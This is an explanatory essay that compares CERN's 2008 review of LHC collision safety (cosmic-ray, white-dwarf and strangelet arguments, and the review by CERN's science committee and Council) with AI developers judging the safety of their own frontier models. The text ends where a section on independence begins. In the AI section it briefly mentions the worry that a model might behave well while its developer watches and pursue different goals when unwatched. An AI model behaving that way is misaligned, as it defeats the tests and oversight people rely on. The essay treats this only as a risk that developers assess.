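# CERN's review of LHC safety compared with AI developers certifying their own models

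## What is being compared, and who decides in each case?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator near Geneva that belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. Physicists use it to collide protons at close to the speed of light in a ring 27 kilometres around. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. CERN had physicists examine that fear, asked external scientists to check the result, and published the argument. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar question whenever they finish a model. They mostly decide for themselves whether it could do very serious harm and whether it is safe enough to release.

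Self-certification means that the organisation that wants to proceed also judges whether proceeding is safe. By that definition, CERN also certified itself. Its management commissioned the safety reports, and CERN (2008) announced the favourable result in the same press release in which its Director-General, Robert Aymar, was "looking forward to the earliest possible LHC start-up". CERN's case differs from that of AI developers in who else reviewed the judgment, how much of it outsiders could read, and who had authority over the people making it.

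### The machine and the four alleged dangers

CERN designed the LHC to collide protons carrying 7 TeV (tera-electronvolts) each, just over 7,000 times the energy in a proton's own mass, and at other times to collide lead nuclei. This is very little energy in everyday terms. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the energy of one proton collision to that of two mosquitoes colliding. But the energy is concentrated in a space far smaller than an atom, and no earlier accelerator had reached such collision energies, so it was reasonable to ask whether the collisions might produce something new and harmful. CERN's member states approved the project in December 1994, according to CERN Courier. The first beams circulated in September 2008, and the first proton collisions followed in 2009. CERN switched the machine off at the end of June 2026 for an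 upgrade and plans to run it again from 2030.

The safety reports dealt with four hypothetical objects. Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate, but if it didn't, it might settle inside the Earth and swallow it. A strangelet, a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei, might convert the matter around it into more strange matter. A vacuum bubble, a region of space in a lower-energy state than ours, might expand and destroy the Earth and perhaps the whole universe. A magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, might cause the protons it encountered to decay.

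Black holes and strangelets took up most of the discussion. Even the idea that the LHC could make a black hole was speculative. As Ellis and his co-authors point out, this could not happen under Einstein's theory of gravity, and only theories with extra dimensions of space left the possibility open. Whether any of the four dangers is possible depends on the laws of physics, not on who operates the collider or why.

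### Who holds which power at CERN

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation that European states created by treaty. Under that treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), they pay for CERN broadly in proportion to national income. The treaty also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

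CERN's highest authority is its Council, made up of representatives of the member states' governments (20 in 2008). Each state has one vote and may send two delegates, one representing the government's administration and the other the country's scientific interests, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The Council sets policy, approves programmes and adopts the budget. It also appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory with a team of directors (the "management") and attends Council meetings without a vote. Two thirds of the member states can dismiss the Director-General.

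The Convention also obliges the Council to set up a Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) of external scientists to advise it. The SPC had 20 members in 2008. CERN's *Scientific Policy Committee Revised Terms of Reference* (2008), drafted for use from January 2009, set out how the committee was to work. The Council appoints scientists of the highest standing for three-year terms on the recommendation of the existing members, who choose each candidate by secret ballot. The chairmen of several CERN committees also sit on it ex officio. The SPC recommends research priorities, examines the laboratory's plans and advises on anything else that affects CERN's science, but it has no power to stop a machine.

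The CERN Council could have refused to let the LHC start, but it was not formally asked to approve the start at its June 2008 session. The Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) reported that it saw no basis for concern about new particles. According to the CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008), the delegates "took note" of this conclusion and agreed to present the SPC's report in open session the next day. They voted on the budget strategy, the pension fund and the staff rules, but the record contains no vote on whether the LHC should start. There was a precedent for such a vote, since CERN's Convention had let a two-thirds majority of the member states decide when one earlier accelerator would begin operating.

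Outside CERN's own structure, there were fewer bodies to appeal to. French and Swiss regulators had reviewed the safety of the beam dump, the carbon block that absorbs the spent beam, according to CERN's public summary, *The safety of the LHC*. CERN's own bodies handled the question about new particles. CERN also has immunity from jurisdiction in its member states, which *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017) lists among the guarantees of its independent functioning. This immunity protects the laboratory from pressure by any one government, but it also leaves outsiders fewer ways to force a halt.

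Outside physicists made up most of the group that wrote CERN's first LHC safety report, but not the group whose report was current when the machine started. The LHC Safety Study Group (LSSG) published the first, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Five of its six members worked at Saclay, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, Aarhus, Oxford and Heidelberg. The later report was the 2008 review by Ellis and his colleagues, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG). Four of that group's five members came from CERN's own theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, came from the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow.

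CERN's 2008 press releases make this a little less clear because they also credit the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Steven Giddings worked. Giddings wrote a long technical paper on black holes with Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the LSAG. The LSAG relied heavily on that paper, but Giddings did not co-write its report. So in 2008 the independence had to come mainly from the people who checked the report, especially the SPC.

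### What a frontier developer decides

When a frontier developer releases a model, it decides to let people outside the company use it, who those people will be, and which protections will stand between them and the model's most dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that the most common worries are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. Some companies add other worries, including that a model might behave well while its developer is watching and pursue different goals when unwatched. Much therefore depends on what people do with the model, or on whether it behaves the same way after a test as during it, and physicists had no such worry when they considered dangers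 such as strangelets at the collider.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve that had done so. Nine of the twelve frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

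OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets thresholds for biological capability. A model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps a novice with only basic training in the field make a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

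The developers write these rules for themselves. Anthropic (2026) called its own policy a "voluntary framework" when it issued a third version in February, so METR's tally describes an older version. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. But the California law leaves each company to define its own thresholds and requires it to describe how it defines and assesses them.

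A developer records its conclusions in several kinds of document with easily confused names. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its test results and safety conclusions. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, published in full or redacted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's risk reports cover the overall risk and the company's reasoning for continuing development and deployment. They appear every three to six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A safety case is more demanding, since it must be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody at CERN called the LSAG report a safety case, but it comes close to being one. It describes the machine and how it will run, goes through the alleged dangers, and gives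 evidence against each.

### Four questions for both sides

The two processes use different words for similar jobs, so it helps to put the same plain questions to each:

1. Who writes the assessment?
2. Who appoints the people who review it?
3. What can the public read?
4. Who can say no?

In 2008, CERN staff wrote most of the LHC safety report, much as an AI developer's staff write its system cards, but the review arrangements differ. CERN's reviewers answered to its Council, which stands above the management, whereas Anthropic selects the external reviewers of its risk reports itself. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its choice has needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in who sits on the company's board.

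CERN published the whole LSAG report on its website with a plain-language summary in ten languages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on publication and redactions, so it allows from the outset for readers seeing less than the company does. At OpenAI, the power to refuse is held within the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisory group has roughly the role that the SPC had at CERN, but its members are OpenAI's own leaders.

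Procedural reform would not remove some of the differences between the two cases. CERN judged one machine before it started, and the public could read the argument before the first LHC collision. An AI developer judges many models a year, and its staff may already be using a model when the company decides whether to release it. In that case, some of the exposure has happened before the decision, which is a good reason for a rule like OpenAI's that requires safeguards during development.

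When certification is repeated, earlier evidence may also stop applying. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* warned that one of the main arguments about black holes, "while entirely valid for the LHC", would need further work before it could be applied to colliders of much higher energy. CERN could leave that work for another decade, but a frontier developer builds a more powerful successor within months and has to check each time whether the old argument still covers it.

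The two kinds of review also reach different kinds of conclusions. The SPC found no danger "of whatever kind" from black holes at the LHC. In frontier frameworks, AI developers make a weaker commitment, that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" a risk or keep it at an acceptable level, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Who decides therefore matters more for AI than it did for the collider. If a physicist shows that a catastrophe cannot happen, and others can check the proof, it makes little difference how much the laboratory wants to start the collider. A judgment that some remaining risk is worth taking is harder to separate from the interests of whoever makes it.

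CERN and the AI developers have different interests in the outcome. CERN relies on government contributions and had no product to sell, though after fourteen years of work on the LHC it did have a stake in the result. The developers are companies that sell the models they are judging, and competitors can sell other products during any delay.

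## How did CERN review the safety of LHC collisions?

CERN's 2008 safety report seems to have gone through a more formal review than the 2003 report had.

### The 2003 report

CERN's management asked for the 2003 report years before the LHC was ready. People had already raised similar fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Ellis and colleagues later explained that CERN wanted a report before the same questions came up about the LHC.

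The members of the LHC Safety Study Group (LSSG) were J. P. Blaizot of Saclay, John Iliopoulos of the École Normale Supérieure, J. Madsen of Aarhus, Graham Ross of Oxford, Hans Specht of Heidelberg and Peter Sonderegger of CERN. CERN published the group's 14-page report in its own monograph series, the Yellow Reports.

The group concentrated on collisions between heavy nuclei, where the main worry was strangelets, but it also considered black holes and magnetic monopoles. It calculated, for example, that a monopole able to destroy protons would destroy only a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth. It found no basis for any conceivable threat. The Council received the group's report in 2003, according to a press release CERN (2008) issued just before the LHC started. In the release, CERN mentions no separate panel of reviewers for the report, so the outside scrutiny in 2003 seems to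 have come mainly from the authors themselves.

### The 2008 report and the paper behind it

CERN's management asked for an update in 2007, according to *The LHC is safe* (Ellis and Alvarez-Gaumé, 2008), the abstract of a talk at CERN. The request seems to have come before news broke of a lawsuit that Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho filed in Hawaii to prevent the LHC from starting. Physics World still described the suit as recent when it covered the new report in 2008, and *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008), a post on the physicists' blog Backreaction, placed the resulting headlines earlier that year. One of the bloggers, a physicist who had worked on microscopic black holes, still thought CERN had been slow and "should have taken these concerns more seriously earlier".

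There were also scientific reasons for an update. RHIC had been running for about seven years, and physicists could use its measurements to test the 2003 argument about strangelets. Theorists had also written a lot about microscopic black holes since 2003. The management asked the new LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG) to review the existing arguments and update them to reflect this work.

Tkachev's four colleagues from CERN were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann. Their report does not explain how the management chose the group. The group set out to consider every speculative scenario in the scientific literature that raised a safety question. That search would not have covered a danger nobody had written about, although the group argued that its method would also work for new suggestions.

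The main report was 15 pages, with an 11-page addendum on strangelets. Most of the detailed work on black holes was in a separate 97-page paper with nine appendices, *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). It examined whether black holes from the LHC could threaten the Earth by swallowing matter if, contrary to theory, they did not evaporate. Wherever Giddings and Mangano met an uncertainty, they chose the assumption least favourable to their conclusion, and they still found no significant risk.

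Giddings was an outsider, but his paper with Mangano carried a CERN preprint number, and Mangano also co-wrote the LSAG report, so the paper wasn't an outside check on that report. Checking the whole case meant reading 123 pages, most of them on black holes.

### The Scientific Policy Committee's review

The CERN Council is above the laboratory's management. Its President, Torsten Åkesson, asked the Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) to examine the LSAG's documents and give the Council "an independent opinion" on their conclusions. The SPC set up a panel of five of its members: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft (a Nobel laureate in physics), Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. The panel received the LSAG report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano.

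The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's four-page report follows the order of the LSAG report. It starts with the comparison between the LHC and cosmic rays (particles from space that strike the Earth and other bodies at very high energies), then discusses the four alleged dangers in turn. For each danger, the panel restated LSAG's argument and gave its reasons for accepting it.

The panel took several established results as given, which was reasonable because many other scientists had used them. It treated the measured rate at which cosmic rays arrive as "well-known". It accepted special relativity, which physicists need to compare a cosmic ray hitting a planet with two beams meeting head-on, and noted that laboratory experiments had tested the theory accurately at similar speeds. It also accepted astronomers' data on white dwarf stars and the particle measurements from RHIC.

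The panel's report contains no new measurements or calculations, and its main figures match the LSAG's. The panel seems to have checked whether the LSAG's conclusions followed from the evidence. It also stated that no other exotic particle discussed in the scientific literature would be dangerous at the LHC, but included no literature survey to support this.

The panel appears to have done more than approve what it was given. It said that most experts dismissed the idea of a stable black hole trapped inside the Earth, but it still called this "conceivable" and examined what it would require. Its caution about more powerful colliders applied to the argument from white dwarfs. An argument from neutron stars could cover higher energies, but the panel noted that it depended on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that still needed confirmation. Readers could therefore see which evidence the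 panel was relying on for the LHC and which it thought needed more work.

The LSAG had concluded that the LHC would not produce vacuum bubbles. The panel went further than it needed to, adding that no future accelerator would cause a catastrophe of this kind either. It based this on head-on collisions between cosmic rays, which reach far higher energies than experiments on Earth ever will.

The full SPC discussed the matter at its meeting on 16 and 17 June 2008. According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008), the panel presented its conclusions to all 20 members, who approved them unanimously before the Council met. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *Revised Terms of Reference* (2008), which it drew up later that year, require only a simple majority for this kind of decision, though they call consensus desirable.

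The SPC's report doesn't record how long the panel members had the documents, whether they asked the authors for changes, or what the full committee discussed, all of which would help an outsider judge how thorough the panel was. It does name the five members and the documents they examined, so other physicists could read those documents and form their own view.

### What the Council did with the result

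The CERN Council met two days after the SPC finished. Delegates heard about collision safety during an oral report by the SPC's chairman, E. Fernandez. The agenda had no separate item for collision safety and listed only the review of the committee's terms of reference under his report. Fernandez was scheduled to speak again in the open session the next day, after a report on the status of the LHC.

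The CERN Council's delegates only took note of the SPC's conclusion. For decisions the Council made at the same session, the record uses phrases such as "unanimously decided" and "unanimously approved". So the Council did not formally adopt the safety reports' conclusion or declare the LHC safe, though the record shows no objection to the reports.

The delegates also seem to have assumed that the machine would run. On the day they heard the SPC's conclusion, they asked the same committee to examine the management's plans for getting the most out of the LHC's heavy-ion collisions, which had prompted the worry about strangelets.

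CERN's leaders publicly treated the safety question as settled. CERN quoted Åkesson as saying that the Director-General, Robert Aymar, had been right to commission the assessment and that all 20 SPC members endorsed its conclusion. Aymar said that the laboratory had now "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary" for safe operation. CERN's announcement accurately described the report as "presented to Council", which is a weaker claim than saying the Council approved it.

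The lack of a vote probably didn't change the outcome, since nobody on the SPC had found a problem. But it meant that no member state had to go on record as accepting the safety argument, so a government with doubts could keep quiet.

The timing would also have made a negative answer awkward. CERN had begun cooling the LHC in January 2007, and by the June 2008 meeting five of its eight sectors were at or close to their operating temperature of 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. At the time, CERN expected the first beams in August, so the Council would have had about two months to deal with any serious flaw the panel found.

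A separate and more formal process covered ordinary industrial and radiation safety. *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007) describes a convention that CERN and the French government signed in July 2000 on the safety of the installations linked to the LHC. The convention had the force of a treaty and also covered the temporary storage of radioactive material.

### Publication, peer review and endorsements

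On 20 June 2008, the day of the Council's open session, CERN made the LSAG report, the addendum on strangelets, the paper by Giddings and Mangano and the SPC's review available for anyone to download. The blog Backreaction listed them all the next day, along with a plain-language summary in four languages. CERN later released the summary in more languages and added complete German and French translations of the LSAG report. Because CERN published the review too, readers could check which of the report's claims the reviewers had accepted.

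CERN's public summary on its website stated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions on Earth as about a million LHC experiments. The LSAG's full report and the SPC both put the figure at about a hundred thousand. The smaller number is still more than enough for the safety argument, but the discrepancy shows why the full report had to be public too.

A commenter on the Backreaction post predicted that worried people would respond to the published result with "of course CERN will find this". Journal peer review could partly address that suspicion, because journal editors, not CERN, choose the referees.

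Anonymous experts in astrophysics and particle physics reviewed the paper by Giddings and Mangano before *Physical Review D* published it. The American Physical Society then named it one of its most significant recent papers and commissioned a commentary from Michael Peskin of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Laboratory, who endorsed the paper's conclusions. These reviews were valuable because much of the black hole argument depended on that paper.

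The LSAG report appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Physics G* on 5 September 2008, five days before the first beam. This was eleven weeks after the Council's June meeting, too late for the publication to inform its discussion. In a press release that day, CERN again reassured the public, quoting Aymar as calling any suggestion of a risk "pure fiction", which is much blunter than anything in the SPC's review.

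CERN also claimed the support of three professional societies of physicists, but these endorsements were not equally strong. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields issued a statement supporting the LSAG report, and the particle and nuclear physics section of the German Physical Society endorsed the report's conclusions. The third society appears to be the UK Institute of Physics, which published the *Journal of Physics G*. For this endorsement, CERN cited the press release announcing the report's publication in that journal. The announcement on phys.org, *LHC switch-on fears are completely unfounded* (2008), described the switch-on as "completely safe". But a publisher's promotion of its own article adds little to the peer review that the article has already had.

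The statements that CERN gathered from famous physicists also vary in whether they mention the LSAG report. Martin Rees, the president of the Royal Society, called the report "excellent", and the Russian physicist V. A. Rubakov told doubters to read it. Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose dismissed the danger without mentioning the report. Their statements show that two leading experts on black holes weren't worried, but not that either had checked the LSAG's work.

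CERN also published or linked to replies to individual critics. Otto Rössler, a former chaos theorist at Tübingen, had questioned whether black holes evaporate. Two experts on gravity, Hermann Nicolai and Domenico Giulini, replied that he had misunderstood general relativity. When Rainer Plaga proposed a different kind of black hole that might be dangerous, Giddings and Mangano answered him in a second paper. They were defending their own safety argument, but the exchange was public, so other physicists could decide who was right.

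CERN sent the first beam into the LHC on 10 September 2008, and the Council met eight days later. The CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Session of Council* (2008) records that the Director-General's report included an "Update on LHC safety", alongside recent VIP visits and the centenary of the physicist Edoardo Amaldi. The delegates took note of it and congratulated everyone involved on the successful start.

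## What argument were the reviewers asked to check?

The SPC panel had to judge an argument that starts with cosmic rays. They have been hitting the Earth and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than the LHC can reach, and the Earth and the stars still exist. It is easy to estimate how many such collisions there have been, but harder to check whether they were enough like the LHC's. A cosmic ray collision sends its debris forward at very high speed, while the LHC might make new particles that barely move. Most of the technical work in 2008 dealt with that difference.

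### The cosmic-ray calculation

A cosmic ray needs far more energy than an LHC proton to produce an equally violent collision. In the LHC, two 7 TeV protons meet head-on, so all 14 TeV can go into making new particles. When a cosmic-ray proton hits a stationary proton, most of its energy carries the debris forward. The energy left for new particles is roughly √(2Em), where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and m is the energy in the mass of the proton it hits, about 0.001 TeV. For this to equal 14 TeV, E has to be about 100,000 TeV, or 10¹⁷ electronvolts (eV). Physicists have observed cosmic rays with a thousand times more energy than that.

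Ellis and colleagues took the number of cosmic rays above 10¹⁷ eV from published measurements, including those of the Pierre Auger Collaboration. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 4.5 billion years old, which is 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ = 3.5 × 10²² collisions

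The LHC's designers expected about a billion proton collisions per second in each of its two largest detectors, for about ten million seconds a year. That comes to about 10¹⁷ collisions in each detector over the planned life of the experiments. Dividing the cosmic-ray total by the total for both detectors gives about 175,000, which the report rounds down to "about a hundred thousand" complete LHC programmes.

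This number depends on which particles make up the cosmic rays. If they are nuclei with a total of A protons and neutrons, each nucleus shares its energy among those particles, so it needs A times as much energy to match the LHC. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls with the square of that energy, so A² times fewer nuclei qualify, but each brings A particles to the collision. The total therefore falls by a factor of about A. For iron, A is 56, so a hundred thousand LHC programmes would shrink to about two thousand. Ellis and his co-authors gave this correction in a note. Giddings and Mangano made their own count using a deliberately low estimate of the flux and got about 10²² divided by A, which is about a third of the LSAG's figure but still far more than the LHC's total.

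Larger bodies have received many more cosmic-ray hits. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has received the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes of collisions. The LSAG estimated the total for all the stars in the visible Universe at about 10³¹ programmes.

The calculation is nearly the whole argument about vacuum bubbles. A bubble would expand regardless of how fast the particles that started it were moving, so any bubbles made by cosmic rays would have consumed large parts of the visible Universe long ago. The argument about magnetic monopoles needs one more step, because monopoles would have to stop inside the Earth to do much damage there. Matter slows a monopole about 100 times as strongly as it slows an ordinary charged particle, so the Earth would have trapped any that cosmic rays made.

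### Why the calculation is not enough for black holes

At the LHC, the momenta of the two beams cancel, so a heavy new particle could be created almost at rest. But any heavy particle created when a cosmic ray hits a stationary target must move fast. According to Giddings and Mangano, a 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would have more than 7,000 times the energy contained in its mass.

If the black holes had an electric charge, this wouldn't matter much. Most would start out charged, because they would form in collisions between charged quarks, and physicists know well how matter slows charged particles. The Earth could stop a black hole with one unit of charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop one of well over 100 TeV. If such black holes were stable and dangerous, they would already have built up inside the Earth and the Sun and destroyed them.

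A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. Giddings and Mangano estimated that it would need roughly three million kilometres of material as dense as the Earth to slow down, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would therefore fly straight through the Earth, so we can't infer from the Earth's survival what would happen if one stayed inside it. This gap in the argument remains however many cosmic rays have hit the planet.

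Most neutral black holes from the LHC would escape too, because they would still be moving faster than the 11 kilometres per second needed to leave the Earth. In the cases Giddings and Mangano tabulated, the chance of trapping one ranged from about 2 in 100,000 to 140 in 100,000. They assumed that the Earth would capture some anyway, and didn't use the low odds to dismiss the danger.

A stable, neutral black hole would also require very strange physics. One quantum process would have to remove its charge while another, based on similar principles, failed to make it evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they admitted that existing knowledge "doesn't strictly rule out such a possibility".

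### How the black-hole argument changed

CERN did not always have to address such an unlikely case. The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the argument changed over nine years. In 1999, around the time RHIC started, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them, under certain assumptions about extra dimensions. CERN answered in a 2003 report that they would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, the particles that quantum theory predicts a black hole gives off until it disappears. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it.

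Johnson's claim that CERN "stopped relying on Hawking radiation" overstates the change. In 2008 Ellis and colleagues still expected any black hole to evaporate before it reached the walls of the detector. But their safety argument no longer depended on this, because they also argued that a black hole that didn't evaporate would be harmless.

A second argument was worth having because no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly, and Giddings and Mangano conceded that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that apparently don't hold. They still thought his conclusion was very secure, since other physicists had reached it by several different routes. They also argued more generally that if quarks and gluons can combine to make a black hole, quantum mechanics should let it turn back into ordinary particles, probably within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. For the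 rest of their paper, they assumed that these arguments were wrong and that the black hole would not decay.

Johnson suggests the changes could be a sign that researchers were working towards a result they wanted. But the 2008 version relied less on untested theory than the 2003 version, and its reviewers could judge it without deciding whether Hawking was right.

### Using dense stars to close the gap

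Giddings and Mangano first worked out how quickly a trapped black hole would grow inside the Earth. The rate at which it gains mass is

πr²ρv

where r is the distance from which it can pull matter in, ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, and v is the relative speed. While r is smaller than an atom, the black hole's gravity has to overcome the electrical forces that hold atomic nuclei in place. Once r is larger, matter flows in more like a fluid.

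How fast a black hole would grow depends mainly on the extra dimensions. In theories that allow the LHC to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances and has its ordinary strength beyond a crossover distance. If the crossover distance is larger, strong gravity pulls matter into the black hole for longer, so it grows faster. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano looked for the fastest possible growth in the Earth. For instance, they assumed the black hole swallowed whole every nucleus it captured, and they ignored the forces that hold rock together.

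The table gives their results for the fastest-growing version of each case. The dimensions include time, so ordinary space and time count as four.

| Total dimensions | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Tens or hundreds of thousands of years | White dwarf: a few thousand years at most |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | White dwarf: up to 80 million years |
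| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | Neutron star: about 10 million years |

With eight or more dimensions, the Sun would die long before the black hole became dangerous. With five or six, the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years on the worst assumptions, so the calculation alone gives little reassurance and the argument also needs evidence from stars.

A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star, about as massive as the Sun but only about as big as the Earth. It is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole that would fly through the Earth. If cosmic rays made such black holes, white dwarfs would have trapped them, and the black holes would have consumed the stars from inside. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old, so either the black holes don't exist or they don't grow dangerously fast.

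This argument works only if enough cosmic rays reach the star, and a strong magnetic field can reduce their energy on the way in. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for white dwarfs with weak fields that were also heavy enough and old enough. They named eight from astronomers' surveys, with estimated ages between 100 million and 2.5 billion years. Even for the oldest, they reported that another measurement gave a lower mass and that astronomers were still checking its distance.

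The number of black holes also depends on what the cosmic rays are made of, as it did on Earth. Giddings and Mangano considered an extreme case in which all the rays were iron nuclei. A suitable white dwarf would still have collected more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. When they also made harsher assumptions about how much of the collision energy goes into the black hole, the total was still more than 100 in fifty million years.

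The star must then have enough matter in the black hole's path to stop it. In six dimensions, stopping the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would take up to 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre, and a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun has twice that. The margin is much smaller in seven dimensions, where it would take 20.2 × 10¹⁵ grams and a star 10% heavier than the Sun has 21 × 10¹⁵, give or take about 10%. This small margin doesn't weaken the conclusion, because in seven dimensions the heaviest black holes would take more than 20 billion years to threaten the Earth anyway, and the lighter ones are much easier to stop.

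Finally, the black hole must grow quickly once it is inside the star. Giddings and Mangano reversed their approach here and looked for the slowest growth. The most serious doubt was whether radiation from the falling matter could push other matter away and protect the star. They found good reasons to think it wouldn't, but they couldn't exclude every such effect. They added that any such effect would probably slow growth in the Earth as well.

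If the crossover distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole would grow too slowly to matter on Earth. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two halves of the argument overlap between about 15 and 200 ångströms, so an error in either number would have to be large to leave a dangerous case that neither half covers.

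Neutron stars are denser than white dwarfs and could stop black holes that white dwarfs can't. But their magnetic fields are so strong that few cosmic rays of the right energy get through. Giddings and Mangano suggested that a cosmic ray might instead hit a companion star orbiting the neutron star and make a neutral black hole there, which could reach the neutron star without being deflected by the magnetic field. Very energetic neutrinos, which have no charge, could also reach the neutron star directly. No experiment had yet detected neutrinos of the required energy, and the companion-star route becomes less reliable if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei. The argument that the LHC was safe didn't depend on either route, because black holes that only a neutron star could stop would grow too slowly to harm the Earth.

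### The argument about strangelets

The argument about strangelets relied much more on earlier collider experiments. A strangelet, if it could exist, would be about as tightly bound as an ordinary nucleus, and collisions between heavy nuclei are far hotter than the temperature at which a nucleus would break apart. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet in such a collision to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Measurements at RHIC supported this comparison. A simple thermal model, which treats the collision as a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, correctly predicted the proportions of different particles, including rare ones with three strange quarks.

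A strangelet would also need many protons and neutrons close together, and the LHC would spread these more thinly than RHIC did. So if RHIC hadn't made strangelets, the LHC was even less likely to. An experiment at RHIC had looked for strangelets and found none. For the types it could detect, it set an upper limit of about one strangelet per million of the most direct gold collisions.

The LSAG used the thermal model to estimate this. It calculated the chance that the LHC would make an ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons in this way, on the reasonable assumption that strangelets of the same size would be rarer. It put that chance at about 10⁻¹³ over the whole programme. The inputs in the report multiply out to between 3 × 10⁻¹³ and 3 × 10⁻¹², but the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

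Another argument was that cosmic-ray iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface for billions of years without destroying the Moon. This argument has the same problem with speed as the one about black holes. A fast strangelet might break up before doing any harm, so physicists had to assume how fast strangelets would be moving. RHIC's later measurements of other particles supported their assumption.

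Ellis and his co-authors promised to test the thermal model again at the LHC. They said this would be among the first analyses and that a thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for a first test. The test could only happen after collisions had started, but a thousand was a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹¹ they expected in total, and the LHC at full intensity would produce a thousand in less than a second. CERN later reported that the early data supported the model.

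### What outsiders could check

The measurements behind the argument were already public. Readers could look up the cosmic-ray flux, the ages of the white dwarfs and the RHIC results in the cited papers.

A schoolteacher could repeat the calculation for the Earth, but checking how a white dwarf slows a black hole required a good knowledge of physics. Giddings and Mangano made that check easier by publishing their formulas and intermediate results, so a specialist who disagreed with one number could change it and see whether the conclusion still held.

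The LSAG also listed the dangers it had considered, which let critics point to others. Besides the metastable black holes that Plaga proposed, people raised the possibility of a runaway fusion reaction in the block that absorbs the beam or an explosion in the liquid helium that cools the magnets, neither of which was in the LSAG report. CERN published answers to both, explaining that nothing compresses the block enough to sustain fusion and that helium is too stable to explode in the way people feared.

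Other physicists studied the black-hole problem independently. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker, in Germany, went through the ways a black hole might evolve and also found no physically sensible route to disaster at the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) took up the same question for a machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy. They used what they described as an improved method to recalculate how many black holes the machine would make and how many the Earth would trap. They also included ways for black holes to form in space that earlier studies had not considered.

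## How independent was CERN's review?

The most careful critics of CERN's review complained that the people judging the danger were physicists who wanted the LHC to run. They did not claim that the LHC was dangerous. Eric Johnson, an American law professor, made this complaint at the greatest length, first in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) and then in his 2017 chapter on judicial review. Before CERN published either of its LHC reports, the physicists Francesco Calogero and Adrian Kent had raised related objections to the safety studies for RHIC, an earlier collider at Brookhaven.

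### The authors and their colleagues

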